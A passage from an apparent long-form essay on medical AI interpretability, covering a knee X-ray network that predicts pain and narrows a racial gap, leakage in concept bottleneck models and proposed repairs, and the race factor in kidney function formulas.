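The network also predicted individual patients' pain better than the grade did. R², the share of the variation in pain that a measure accounts for, was 0.16 for the network and 0.10 for the grade. Part of that advantage might have come from the network's finer scale, so the team sorted its scores into five levels, each with as many knees as the corresponding grade. R² fell only to 0.15, and the new levels agreed with the grade for only 49% of knees. Known radiological features, including the grade, explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, but adjusting for them did not weaken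 the score's relationship with pain.

The network reduced the racial gap more when its training data included Black patients. The team retrained it without any Black patients, and then on five sets of the same size that included them. The networks trained on the mixed sets reduced the gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for the network trained without Black patients.

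The team simulated eligibility for knee replacement to see how this could affect treatment. Official guidelines require only some evidence of damage on the X-ray, but patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. If eligibility requires severe pain and a grade of at least 3, 11% of Black patients' knees qualify. If the network's score replaces the grade, with the same total number of knees classed as severe, the proportion doubles to 22%. The share of Black patients' knees that are severely painful but ineligible falls from 51% to 40%. In the study's records, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of surgery that other patients had, and about twice the odds of taking opioids. The team calls its surgery analysis speculative because it could not observe how surgeons decide or test whether patients would do better under the new rule.

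### Is the pain in the knee?

Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, told Stanford HAI, "The pain is in the knee." He argued that if it were not, even AI would fail to find it there. The published study more cautiously suggests that much of the pain stems from factors within the knee.

Leskovec's argument depends on an X-ray containing information only about the state of the knee. Researchers at Dartmouth have since shown that the same X-rays contain much more. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified, with over 95% accuracy, the clinic where an X-ray was taken. Patients and their outcomes differed between clinics, so a network could predict outcomes partly by recognising the clinic. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* describes another study, in which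 networks predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. When the researchers removed one source of hidden information, the networks learned to use another.

Such shortcuts are common in medical imaging. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 framework for detecting them, cites models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it.

Pierson's team had checked for the simplest version of this problem, in which the network merely recognises clinics. They trained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. Average R² was 0.13, still above the grade's 0.10, and the racial gap in pain shrank by 31%, compared with 7% for the grade. Recognising clinics could not have produced these results, because each test clinic was absent from the training data. The link between the network's score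 and pain weakened but remained after adjustment for site, age, body mass index, past knee injury and several other factors.

The 43% may overstate how much of the gap knee damage explains, because the score could measure damage and also pick up race. The team showed that the score predicted pain within each racial group, so it was not simply a disguised record of race, but a score that did both could also predict pain within each group. Suppose that Black patients report 9 points more pain than others with equally damaged knees, and that one point of damage goes with one point of pain. A score that measured damage perfectly but added 3 points for every Black patient would predict pain within each group as well as a pure measure of damage. Yet the equation would show a gap of 6 points instead of 9 and attribute the difference to the knee. A network trained without Black patients could hardly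 learn to add points for race, and it still reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. That is a safer estimate of how much the knee damage visible on X-rays explains, although it probably misses any kind of damage that is more common among Black patients.

The 27% of the score's variance that known features don't explain may reflect something radiologists have no name for. Some of it could also be ordinary spurs and narrowing that the network measured better than the records did. Pierson's team used the same records as Koh and colleagues, with the same zeros for people whose features nobody had scored, and a single radiologist had scored most of the rest.

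Neither measure explained most of the variation in pain. An R² of 0.16 leaves 84% unexplained, partly because pain is hard to measure. Hill, Byrum and colleagues report in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* that a questionnaire score has to change by about 20 points before one can be confident that the change is real. Causes outside the knee presumably account for some of the rest. In *Factors associated with predicting knee pain using knee X-ray and personal factors*, Kim (2024) analysed a national survey of 5,191 Koreans. Among people whose X-rays looked normal, those with depression and those living in rural areas were more likely to have knee pain. However, Kim used the Kellgren-Lawrence grade to decide which X-rays were normal, so some of these knees may have had damage that the grade overlooks. Chronic pain can also cause depression, so the pain may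 have come first.

Finally, a feature of the knee may predict pain without causing it. People put less weight on a painful knee, and over the years that could change the bone. Only an intervention on the feature could show whether it causes pain. Pierson's team established that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, which undermines the older inference that any pain the grade doesn't explain must come from outside the knee. How much of the racial gap in pain comes from the knee is still uncertain.

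### The search for the missing features

Pierson and her colleagues could not say which features their network used. Their heat maps showed that it relied mostly on the joint space and the area around it, but a bright patch could mark either a spur or a change in the texture of the bone.

In 2023, Hill and colleagues trained a similar network on more than 50,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They cropped each image tightly around a single knee, partly to remove marks that could reveal the clinic. The network's R² for pain was 0.14, close to the earlier result, but this was not an independent replication because both studies used the same patients. Of 3,668 test X-rays with grade 0, 710 were of painful knees, and the network flagged a little over half of those. It did worse on grade 4, the most severe, where it identified only 13 of the 88 knees that hurt little or not at all.

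When Hill and colleagues counted a knee as painful if its pain score was below 90, 42% of all test knees were painful, compared with 54% of the knees the network flagged. The signal is real, but with so many false alarms it is too weak to guide the care of an individual patient. The researchers also could not name the features behind the signal, and left that question to later research.

Studies using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows soft tissue as well as bone, point to inflammation as a possible explanation. *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* describes a network by Chang and colleagues that distinguished painful from painless knees on MRI scans with an AUC of 0.808. In most of the painful knees, the regions that influenced the network's prediction showed effusion-synovitis (excess fluid and an inflamed joint lining). *A deep learning method for predicting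 knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* reports a lower AUC of 0.72 for pain and gives the same explanation, noting that the fluid is clearly visible on MRI. Doctors have a name for inflammation and can treat it, so this is the kind of answer an overseer would want. But it does not identify what Pierson's network found, because X-rays do not show synovitis directly.

Radiologists' concepts may capture more about pain than the grade's poor performance suggests. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* modelled pain using features that radiologists had scored by eye. The X-ray features did slightly better than the more detailed MRI features, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the link between X-rays and pain has been underestimated. Some of the information missing from the grade may be lost when radiologists combine the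 individual features into one score.

*Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* describes work by Guan and colleagues on predicting which patients' pain would worsen by at least 9 points over four years. Combining X-rays with patients' risk factors gave better predictions than either alone.

Irfan and colleagues have since built another bottleneck model. It measures narrowing, spurs and sclerosis separately and then combines them into a grade, so a doctor can trace every prediction back to its measurements. One version scored 0.84 on a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Like the 2020 model, it is designed to reproduce the grade, so it cannot detect pain that the grade does not reflect.

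*Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* (2026) predicts a third target, whether a patient will have a knee replaced, without using the Kellgren-Lawrence grade as an input. The grade can still influence the forecasts, because surgeons have long considered it and a model trained on past operations can learn their habits. Like the pneumonia risk scores, the forecasts are therefore better suited to planning than to deciding whom to treat.

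### What an overseer gains and loses

With the bottleneck model, a radiologist can check each step. If a high grade came from a spur the model reported, she can look at the X-ray and correct the spur score if there is no spur. A patient can contest the grade in the same terms, perhaps with a second radiologist's opinion. If the model starts to fail at a new hospital, staff can compare its concept scores with their own readings to find which scores are wrong.

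But all of these checks compare the model with radiologists, and none tests whether the radiologists' grade is a good basis for treatment. A Black patient in severe pain might have an X-ray graded 1. Even if the bottleneck model identified every concept correctly and explained its grade faithfully, she would still be unlikely to get surgery. Nobody could find this problem by correcting the model's concepts, because they are all correct. Pierson's team found it by using patients' own reports of their pain, which are not among the radiologists' concepts.

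The pain network gives an overseer that outside check. It can show that a standard measure works worse for some groups, and it can identify patients whom the measure may have failed. But the overseer loses most control over individual cases. A radiologist who doubts a score has no concept to correct and cannot tell whether the score reflects damaged bone, body weight or the make of the X-ray machine. A patient who gets a low score learns only that the network predicted little pain from her X-ray. That is hard for her to dispute, and she may feel accused of exaggerating.

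Pierson and her colleagues proposed showing doctors the score and a heat map to aid their judgement, but warned that doctors may give such predictions the wrong weight. A more cautious use would be to audit the grade. A hospital could ask radiologists to examine the knees for which the network's score and the grade disagree most, using MRI where possible. If they found a feature they could recognise reliably, they could add it to the bottleneck model's list of concepts, and other radiologists could then check it. Doctors would still need evidence that treating the feature relieves pain before operating because of it.

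## When the list of human concepts is incomplete

Radiologists cannot add the missing features to a list of concepts until someone works out what the pain network responds to. Until then, a concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from scores for named concepts, would have to predict pain from an incomplete list. Training often produces a model that predicts well anyway, because its scores for the named concepts also carry the missing information. This is called leakage, and it is worse for an overseer than poor predictions because it makes the concept names misleading.

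### Two facts in one score

Suppose a model must predict whether a knee hurts, and its only concept is "bone spur". In one batch, the X-rays are too blurry to show spurs clearly, and radiologists recorded spurs in 62.5% of the knees. Half of the knees have a change in bone texture that nobody has named. These are exactly the knees that hurt, and the change is equally common in knees with and without a spur.

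The best score for predicting spurs is 0.625 for every knee in this batch. But if every knee gets that score, the final stage cannot distinguish painful knees from painless ones. Suppose instead that the concept stage gives 0.61 to knees with normal texture and 0.64 to knees with the change. The final stage can then predict pain correctly for every knee by checking whether the score is above 0.625.

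Joint training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. With average squared errors, the two options compare as follows.

| "Bone spur" scores | Error in the concept | Error in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 for every knee | 0.234375 | 0.25 |
| 0.61 or 0.64, depending on texture | 0.234600 | 0 |

Encoding the second fact in the score adds 0.000225 to the concept error and removes 0.25 from the error in the answer. The uniform score would give a lower total error only if λ were above 1,111, and even then the model could use 0.624 and 0.626 instead. Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training adjusts both stages in small steps that reduce the total error, and a slight difference between the scores reduces it. A doctor who checks the concept won't notice the difference, because 0.61 and 0.64 both count as "spur present".

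### How researchers found and measured leakage

Two teams described the problem in 2021. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits. They trained a network to score the remaining digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", for which the right answer was always no. A second network then predicted from those two scores whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network had finished training before the second task began, so it had not been trained to encode the answer. Its scores still leaked information about the digit because they depended on how much each image looked like a four or a five.

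A second experiment left out a concept on purpose. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, and the model's named concepts covered only two of them. A predictor given the true signs of those two numbers had an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

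Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?* They made models predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade through a single concept, trying each of the ten in turn. A predictor given the concept's recorded value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. The single number that was meant to represent one radiological feature contained most of the model's information about the grade. Models whose two stages were trained separately did little or no better than the predictor given the recorded value.

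*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of leakage. Both use mutual information, I(a, b), which is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The total uncertainty about b is its entropy, H(b).

concepts-task leakage = [I(predicted concept, answer) − I(true concept, answer)] / H(answer)

interconcept leakage = I(predicted concept 1, predicted concept 2) / √(H₁H₂) − the same quantity for the true concepts

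Here H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two concepts. Negative results count as zero, and the measures average over all concepts or all pairs. In the blurry X-rays, the presence of a spur gives no information about pain, but the "bone spur" score predicts pain perfectly, so concepts-task leakage is 1, the maximum.

The team tested its measures on invented datasets for which it knew every relevant concept. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine kinds of model. A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and a very large λ could stop the models from learning the task properly. Leakage also rose in seven of nine kinds of model when the final stage could only add up weighted concepts and the true relationship was more complicated.

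A low leakage score does not prove that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, and one scored almost zero because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer directly from the image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, so that the labels no longer contain any information about the images or the answers. If the model still predicts well, it must be using information from something other than the labels. The paper reports strong leakage in a "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from a pretrained vision-language model instead of human annotators. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) adds that concept labels from vision-language models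 can differ considerably from those of experts.

### Why correction fails

Suppose a radiologist gets sharper images of the blurry knees and correctly changes every "bone spur" score to 1 or 0. Her corrections remove the only information the final stage had about bone texture. It still predicts pain for any score above 0.625, so it now predicts pain for every knee with a spur and for no others. Since spurs are unrelated to pain in this batch, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

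Parisini and colleagues observed such losses in pairs of models that nearly matched each other in accuracy on both the concepts and the task. They replaced all predicted concepts with the true values and compared the result with that of a final stage trained on true values from the start.

| Dataset | Task accuracy of both models | Shortfall after correction, less leaky model | Shortfall after correction, leakier model |
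|---|---|---|---|
| Columns of numbers | 99% | 0 points | 30.1 points |
| Drawings of flat shapes | 96.5% | 0 points | 13.9 points |
| Pictures of solid shapes | 100% | 0 points | 67.4 points |

The leakier model in the last row had identified every concept correctly before anyone intervened, but replacing its scores with the true concept values cut its accuracy to about a third. Across six datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, though the weakest correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

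Leakage also spoils explanations. Suppose two patients have the same bone spur, but one has a score of 0.64 and the other 0.61. The first would learn that the model predicted pain because of the spur, while the second would get the opposite prediction. Neither could find out why their predictions differed, and a second opinion about the spur would not help.

A developer can try to block this leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final stage, but the missing information is then lost. In the three datasets from which Parisini's team removed concepts, rounded models were 94% to 100% accurate with the full list and 65% to 79% accurate with the shortened one. Rounding may not stop all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

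### When a score deserves its name

Marconato and colleagues give a formal account of when a model's variable matches a person's concept. They imagine someone with a set of knobs, one for each thing that can vary in the world, who watches the model's variables while she turns them. She can safely give a variable the name "bone spur" under two conditions:

- As long as she leaves the spur knob alone, the variable does not respond to any other knob.
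- As she turns the spur knob up, the variable on average always rises or always falls.

In symbols, the variable has the form m = μ(h, n), where h is the human concept, n is random noise unrelated to anything else, and μ on average moves in one direction as h increases. The first condition, that m depends only on h and noise, excludes mixtures, and the second, that μ on average moves in one direction, excludes scrambled codes, such as a variable that is high for small spurs, low for medium ones and high again for large ones. The score in the blurry X-rays violates the first condition, because a change in bone texture moves it from 0.61 to 0.64 while the spur stays the same.

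If all the scores match their concepts, leakage is impossible. Each score then depends only on its own concept and on noise, so changing a fact that is not on the list cannot alter any of them. To prove this, Marconato and colleagues consider an answer that depends only on unlisted facts, and they set those facts independently of the listed ones. (Otherwise a spur could be a legitimate clue to bone texture, simply because the two often occur together.) They define leakage, Λ, as the advantage of the best predictor that sees the scores over the best predictor that doesn't, and show that

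I(scores, answer) ≤ Λ ≤ I(unlisted facts, answer).

The right-hand side limits what the scores can leak to the information the unlisted facts give about the answer. When the scores contain no information about those facts, Λ is zero. The reverse does not hold, because a scrambled score can be free of leakage and still not measure the concept it is named after.

A match can also fail on unfamiliar data. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, a model learns to recognise the shape and size of figures that always appear in the centre of the picture. When the figures later appear near the corners, the scores for shape and size also reveal position. Checking for a match is hard because it requires labels from the particular person who will use the model, and the researchers know of no measure suited to concepts that influence one another. They accept an approximate match, since people often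 understand each other without agreeing exactly on what words mean.

Even a perfect match would not supply the missing concept. It would leave the model honest about spurs and unable to predict the pain.

### Unnamed dimensions beside the named concepts

The simplest repair is to give the final stage both the named scores and some unnamed numbers that the model computes from the image. Developers hope these numbers will capture the information the list omits, so that the named scores can keep their meaning.

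Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the task with three numbers by adding one unlabelled unit to the two named ones. The unit did not reliably learn the missing concept. Its AUC for predicting that concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and the named scores kept leaking information. The training did not specify which information each unit should represent.

A model may also come to rely on the unnamed numbers, often called a side channel, and ignore the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by running each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel's input replaced by values that are typical of the training data but do not depend on the image. The share of predictions that stay the same is the model's "sidechannel independence score". A score of 60% means that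 replacing the input changes four predictions in ten. Developers can also penalize differences between the two runs during training.

Debot and Marra found that leading models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels. The penalty reduced this dependence and made the models respond better to corrections, though a high penalty is likely to lower accuracy somewhat. A model can rely heavily on a side channel even when no concept is missing. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that rule, so a model whose final stage only computes a weighted sum will use the side channel.

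*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field has been too critical of leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A leak-free model with an incomplete list is less accurate and still cannot fully explain the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to make as few errors as possible after a person has corrected all the concepts. The unnamed information then supplements the corrections instead of being lost when they are made, and he calls such leakage "benign".

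This is a good answer to the radiologist's problem, because her corrections would improve the predictions again, but it helps less when someone needs the reasons for a prediction. Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers and can be given corrected concepts during training. These models leaked at every setting tried, and the team argues that their good response to correction is weak evidence that people can understand them. Espinosa Zarlenga himself considers it a legitimate worry that leaked information could include shortcuts that fail in new conditions. With an explicit side channel, an overseer can at least measure how often the unnamed part decided the outcome.

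### Revising the list when known concepts conflict

Another repair is to find the missing concept and add it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, call a missing concept "frustrating" when it disturbs the relationship between known concepts, and they look for this disturbance as a sign that the list is incomplete. They imagine a navigator who believes that the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. She expects one to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, because both distances also depend on depth, which is not on her list.

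Their method has five steps.

1. Train a bottleneck model on the known concepts. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers by which a large pretrained network represents its inputs.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the same numbers down into many unnamed features, each with its own direction.
3. Train an ordinary network on the task and use it to weight the directions by how strongly they affect uncertain predictions.
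4. For each pair of known concepts, look for an unnamed feature whose relationship to both of them conflicts with their relationship to each other.
5. Work out what the feature means, add it to the list and retrain.

The fourth step depends only on plus and minus signs. Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.2, and an unnamed feature has a similarity of −0.6 to each. The product of the feature's two similarities is +0.36, which suggests that the distances should rise and fall together, but their direct similarity of −0.2 suggests the opposite. Because the signs disagree, the frustration for this pair is 0.36. This pattern is logically possible, but it suggests that something outside the list affects both concepts.

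For simple simulated data, the team derived the best accuracy that known concepts allow:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(signal within reach / (signal out of reach + noise))

The signal within reach is what the known concepts reveal about the answer, directly or through their correlation with the unknown ones. If it equals the denominator, accuracy is 75%. A frustrating concept can counteract the known ones and shrink this signal. If only a third of it remains, accuracy falls to 67%. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate and distorted the relationships among their concepts. Ordinary networks did about as well under frustration as when the unknown concepts reinforced the known ones.

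The evidence from real data is thinner. In one test, models had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, at first using only positive and negative sentiment. In another, they had to distinguish gulls from terns, initially using only white upperparts and a gull-like shape. Adding a third concept (sentiment intensity for the headlines, a solid wing pattern for the birds) reduced the frustration between the first two in both tests. The p-value was 0.0488 each time, barely below the conventional 0.05 threshold. The researchers had also chosen the third concept in advance because it formed a frustrating trio with the others. The tests therefore show that frustration falls when someone adds the right concept, but not that the method can help people find a concept they don't already know.

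It would also miss some gaps. The change in bone texture was unrelated to spurs, so it would not disturb the relationships among known concepts, even if it mattered a great deal for pain. An auditor who finds no frustration should still compare the bottleneck model's accuracy with an ordinary network's.

### Arranging the concepts in a causal graph

An ordinary bottleneck model predicts the answer directly from all its concepts, as though each were a separate cause. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough". A reader could conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer. To fix this, they place the concepts in a causal graph, so that information flows along its arrows.

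First, a language model proposes concepts for the task, and a filter removes those that are too long, too similar to others or absent from the data. If the images have no concept labels, a vision-language model supplies them. A standard algorithm then searches the data for causal structure and leaves a link undirected where the data don't determine its direction. For each undirected link, a language model uses retrieved scientific literature to choose a direction or delete the link. It answers ten times, and the most frequent answer is used. Finally, the bottleneck model learns to compute each concept as a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that can change from one input to the next. Experts can replace any of these steps by supplying the concepts or the graph themselves.

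De Felice and colleagues checked the graphs against published networks whose true arrows they knew. The table gives the number of wrong links.

| Network | True arrows | Ordinary bottleneck | Data alone | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
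| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The graphs are far better than the ordinary arrangement, but the larger ones still contain many errors. The language model helped most with Asia and Sachs, two well-known benchmarks that may have been in its training data. It could do worse in a new domain where nobody has published the answer.

The models predicted about as accurately as ordinary networks, and the graph made corrections more useful. When a person corrects a cause, the model updates the concepts that depend on it. The graph can also block an unwanted influence. In an invented hiring task, attractiveness affected whether an applicant counted as "qualified", which in turn affected the decision to hire. Setting "qualified" by hand reduced the effect of attractiveness on the decision to zero. In an ordinary bottleneck model with a linear final stage, the same change raised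 the effect from 12.3% to 21.9%, because attractiveness still had a direct connection to the decision.

However, the causal design does not prevent leakage. Each concept comes with a set of unnamed numbers, computed from the input, that determine the weights in its sum. Even if the arrows are right, their strengths depend on these numbers. When the researchers removed concepts from the Asia data, the causal model's accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 56.0% for the ordinary model with a linear final stage. They explain that the unnamed numbers carried the information the remaining concepts lacked.

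### Arrows between concepts that are not causes

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) points out that causal explanations in terms of concepts require a reliable model of the real mechanisms that connect those concepts. Human concepts do not always make such a model possible. That depends more on what the list of concepts omits and what each concept groups together than on whether each concept causes the outcome.

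Including a concept that is only an effect is harmless. The graph can show an arrow from "lung cancer" to "cough", which correctly implies that cough medicine won't prevent cancer. A proxy such as asthma in the pneumonia data is riskier. If the list omits intensive care, an arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death correctly describes a hospital that treats asthmatics first. If the hospital changes that policy, asthma still affects the risk of death but now raises it.

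When the list omits a common cause of two concepts, no arrow between them is right. Smoking can stain a person's fingers and give them cancer. If "smoker" is missing from the list, stained fingers and cancer will be correlated in the data, but an arrow in either direction would be false. Deleting the arrow would be causally correct but would leave the correlation unexplained. Some kinds of graph can mark a hidden common cause, but De Felice and colleagues leave these to future work. Their method is therefore weakest when the list of concepts is incomplete, which is when people most need a repair.

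Some human concepts, such as total cholesterol, mix several causes. An arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease in a causal graph has no definite strength, because the effect depends on which component changes. Even with better literature, someone would have to split the concept into its components before drawing the arrow.

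## Race in the kidney function formula

Race is another familiar concept that may group several causes together. From 1999 to 2021, the standard formulas that American doctors used to estimate kidney function multiplied the result by a fixed number if the patient was Black, 1.210 in a formula from 1999 and 1.159 in its 2009 successor. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) quotes a kidney specialist who recalls that laboratory reports typically gave two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The formulas were completely transparent, but doctors did not know why this term improved the estimates. The race term also kept some Black patients from gaining waiting time for a transplant as early as white patients with the same test results.

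### One blood test, two results

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. A rate of 90 millilitres per minute or more is normal. To measure it directly, a clinic has to infuse a tracer into the patient's veins and collect carefully timed samples of blood and urine. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, explain that this is often impractical, so doctors usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood.

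In a stable patient, the body produces creatinine about as fast as the kidneys remove it, so roughly:

creatinine level in the blood = creatinine produced per minute / filtration rate

A high level can mean that the kidneys filter slowly or that the body produces a lot of creatinine, for instance because the person is muscular. The blood test cannot separate the two, so the formulas use other facts about the patient as clues to production. For men with a raised creatinine level, the 2009 formula was

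estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

A 58-year-old man with 3.51 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood gets an estimate of 18.0 if he is white and 20.9 (18.0 × 1.159) if he is Black. The factor in the 1999 formula would have raised an estimate of 18 to 21.8.

This matters because US transplant rules use a GFR threshold to determine when waiting time starts. *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) sets out the rule. An adult's waiting time starts on the day of registration if their GFR is already 20 or less, on the later day it falls to 20, or when regular dialysis begins, whichever comes first. The white man can start accumulating time at once, while the Black man has to wait until his result without the factor falls to 17.3 or he needs dialysis.

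*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021) estimated the delay from the records of Black patients with chronic kidney disease. The factor raised their estimates by 4.8 on average. Without it, they would have reached an estimate below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

### The statistical case for the factor

The 1999 formula came from a trial of low-protein diets in people with kidney disease. The researchers had measured the patients' filtration rates directly, so they could look for the combination of simpler facts that best predicted those rates. They fitted the formula to 1,070 patients and checked it on another 558. They kept race in the formula because Black patients had higher measured rates than other patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. The 2009 formula used data from 8,254 people in ten studies, 2,601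 of them Black, and the difference was 15.9%.

The factor was thus an ordinary regression result. It corrected for creatinine levels in Black participants that were about 13% higher than the formula would otherwise predict at a given filtration rate, and did not mean that Black people have better kidneys. In the data used to build the 2009 formula, estimates were right on average for both groups with the factor and too low for Black participants without it.

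The data on race were much cruder than the data on kidney function. Mohottige and colleagues report that staff in the diet trial assigned each patient's race by skin colour, and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as white. Racial classification was also inconsistent in the studies behind the 2009 formula. Some took place in Europe, where "Black" may describe a different population than in the United States.

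The formula also worked poorly outside the United States. Researchers found substantial errors in South Africa and Ghana, and the factor made the formula considerably overestimate kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. A fixed biological difference between Black people and everyone else should have shown up in those places too. The factor seems to have reflected something about the particular Americans in the original studies, much as the asthma term in the pneumonia model reflected how particular hospitals treated asthmatics.

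The factor's accuracy was disputed even for Americans. The study that found the delay of 1.9 years also found that, among patients with low measured rates, estimates made without the factor were closer to the measurements. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* (2021) used data from the same cohort and objected to how the study had chosen this subgroup. Direct measurements contain some error, so a group selected for low measurements will include some people whose result was low by chance, and their estimates will tend to look too high. The same apparent error appeared in non-Black patients selected this way, for whom the formula used no factor. When patients were selected by their estimates instead, the formula with the factor showed no bias for Black patients. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the delay, which depends only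 on when each version of the estimate crosses 20.

### What race may have stood for

The creators of both formulas suggested muscle as an explanation. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023), which argues for keeping the race factor, cites a national survey in which Black Americans had 11% more muscle on average than white Americans. If creatinine rose in proportion to muscle, that would account for most of the 13%. Mohottige and colleagues reply that the studies cited in 1999 recruited unrepresentative samples and lacked validated ways to measure muscle.

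Better data have not supported the muscle explanation. Hsu, Yang and Parikh (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, studied 1,248 adults with kidney disease, using data that included their daily creatinine excretion. Leaving race out of the formula made the estimates for Black participants too low, even after adjusting for many influences on creatinine other than the kidneys. Using the percentage of a person's African genetic ancestry instead of race gave similar estimates, which suggests that part of the explanation may be genetic.

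Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025), in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, propose a specific candidate. They searched the genomes of 18,979 Americans of mixed African and European ancestry, none with diagnosed kidney disease, for variants associated with higher creatinine. The strongest association was next to GATM, a gene for an enzyme that helps the body make creatine, which muscles turn into creatinine. The leading variant appears in 41% of copies of that stretch of DNA in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in Europeans. Most of the variants in the region are also associated with higher GATM activity. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (2026) also links this region to estimated kidney function, in cohorts from across Africa.

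If the variant does raise creatinine, race is a poor substitute for it. Each person has two copies of the gene. At a variant frequency of 41%, about a third of people of African ancestry carry no copy of the variant (0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35), but the old formulas would still have raised their kidney function estimates.

Sharma and colleagues go further, concluding that such variants explain the whole difference, because the link between ancestry and creatinine disappeared once they adjusted for a score built from ten variants. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They chose the ten partly because the variants are much more common, or much rarer, in people of African ancestry, so the score is itself a rough measure of ancestry. They also built and tested the score on the same people and did not measure anyone's filtration rate. The GATM region plausibly causes part of the difference, and diet,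 muscle and other genes may also contribute.

### Equations without race

Some hospitals simply stopped applying the factor. In 2021, the research group behind the 2009 formula instead refitted it to the same data without a race term, so that every coefficient could adjust. The group also tested formulas based on cystatin C, a protein in the blood that depends less on muscle and diet. It compared all the formulas with direct measurements in 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. In the table, a positive error means that the typical estimate was too high.

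| Formula | Error, Black patients | Error, others | Within 30% of measurement, Black patients | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race factor | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009 creatinine, factor removed | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

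Deleting the race factor changed the error from 3.7 in one direction to 7.1 in the other. Refitting the formula without race split the error between the groups, but the gap between their errors stayed at about 7.5, more than twice the gap with the race factor. When creatinine is the only blood marker, a formula without race has to be too low for one group or too high for the other, because it has no input that identifies whose creatinine runs high.

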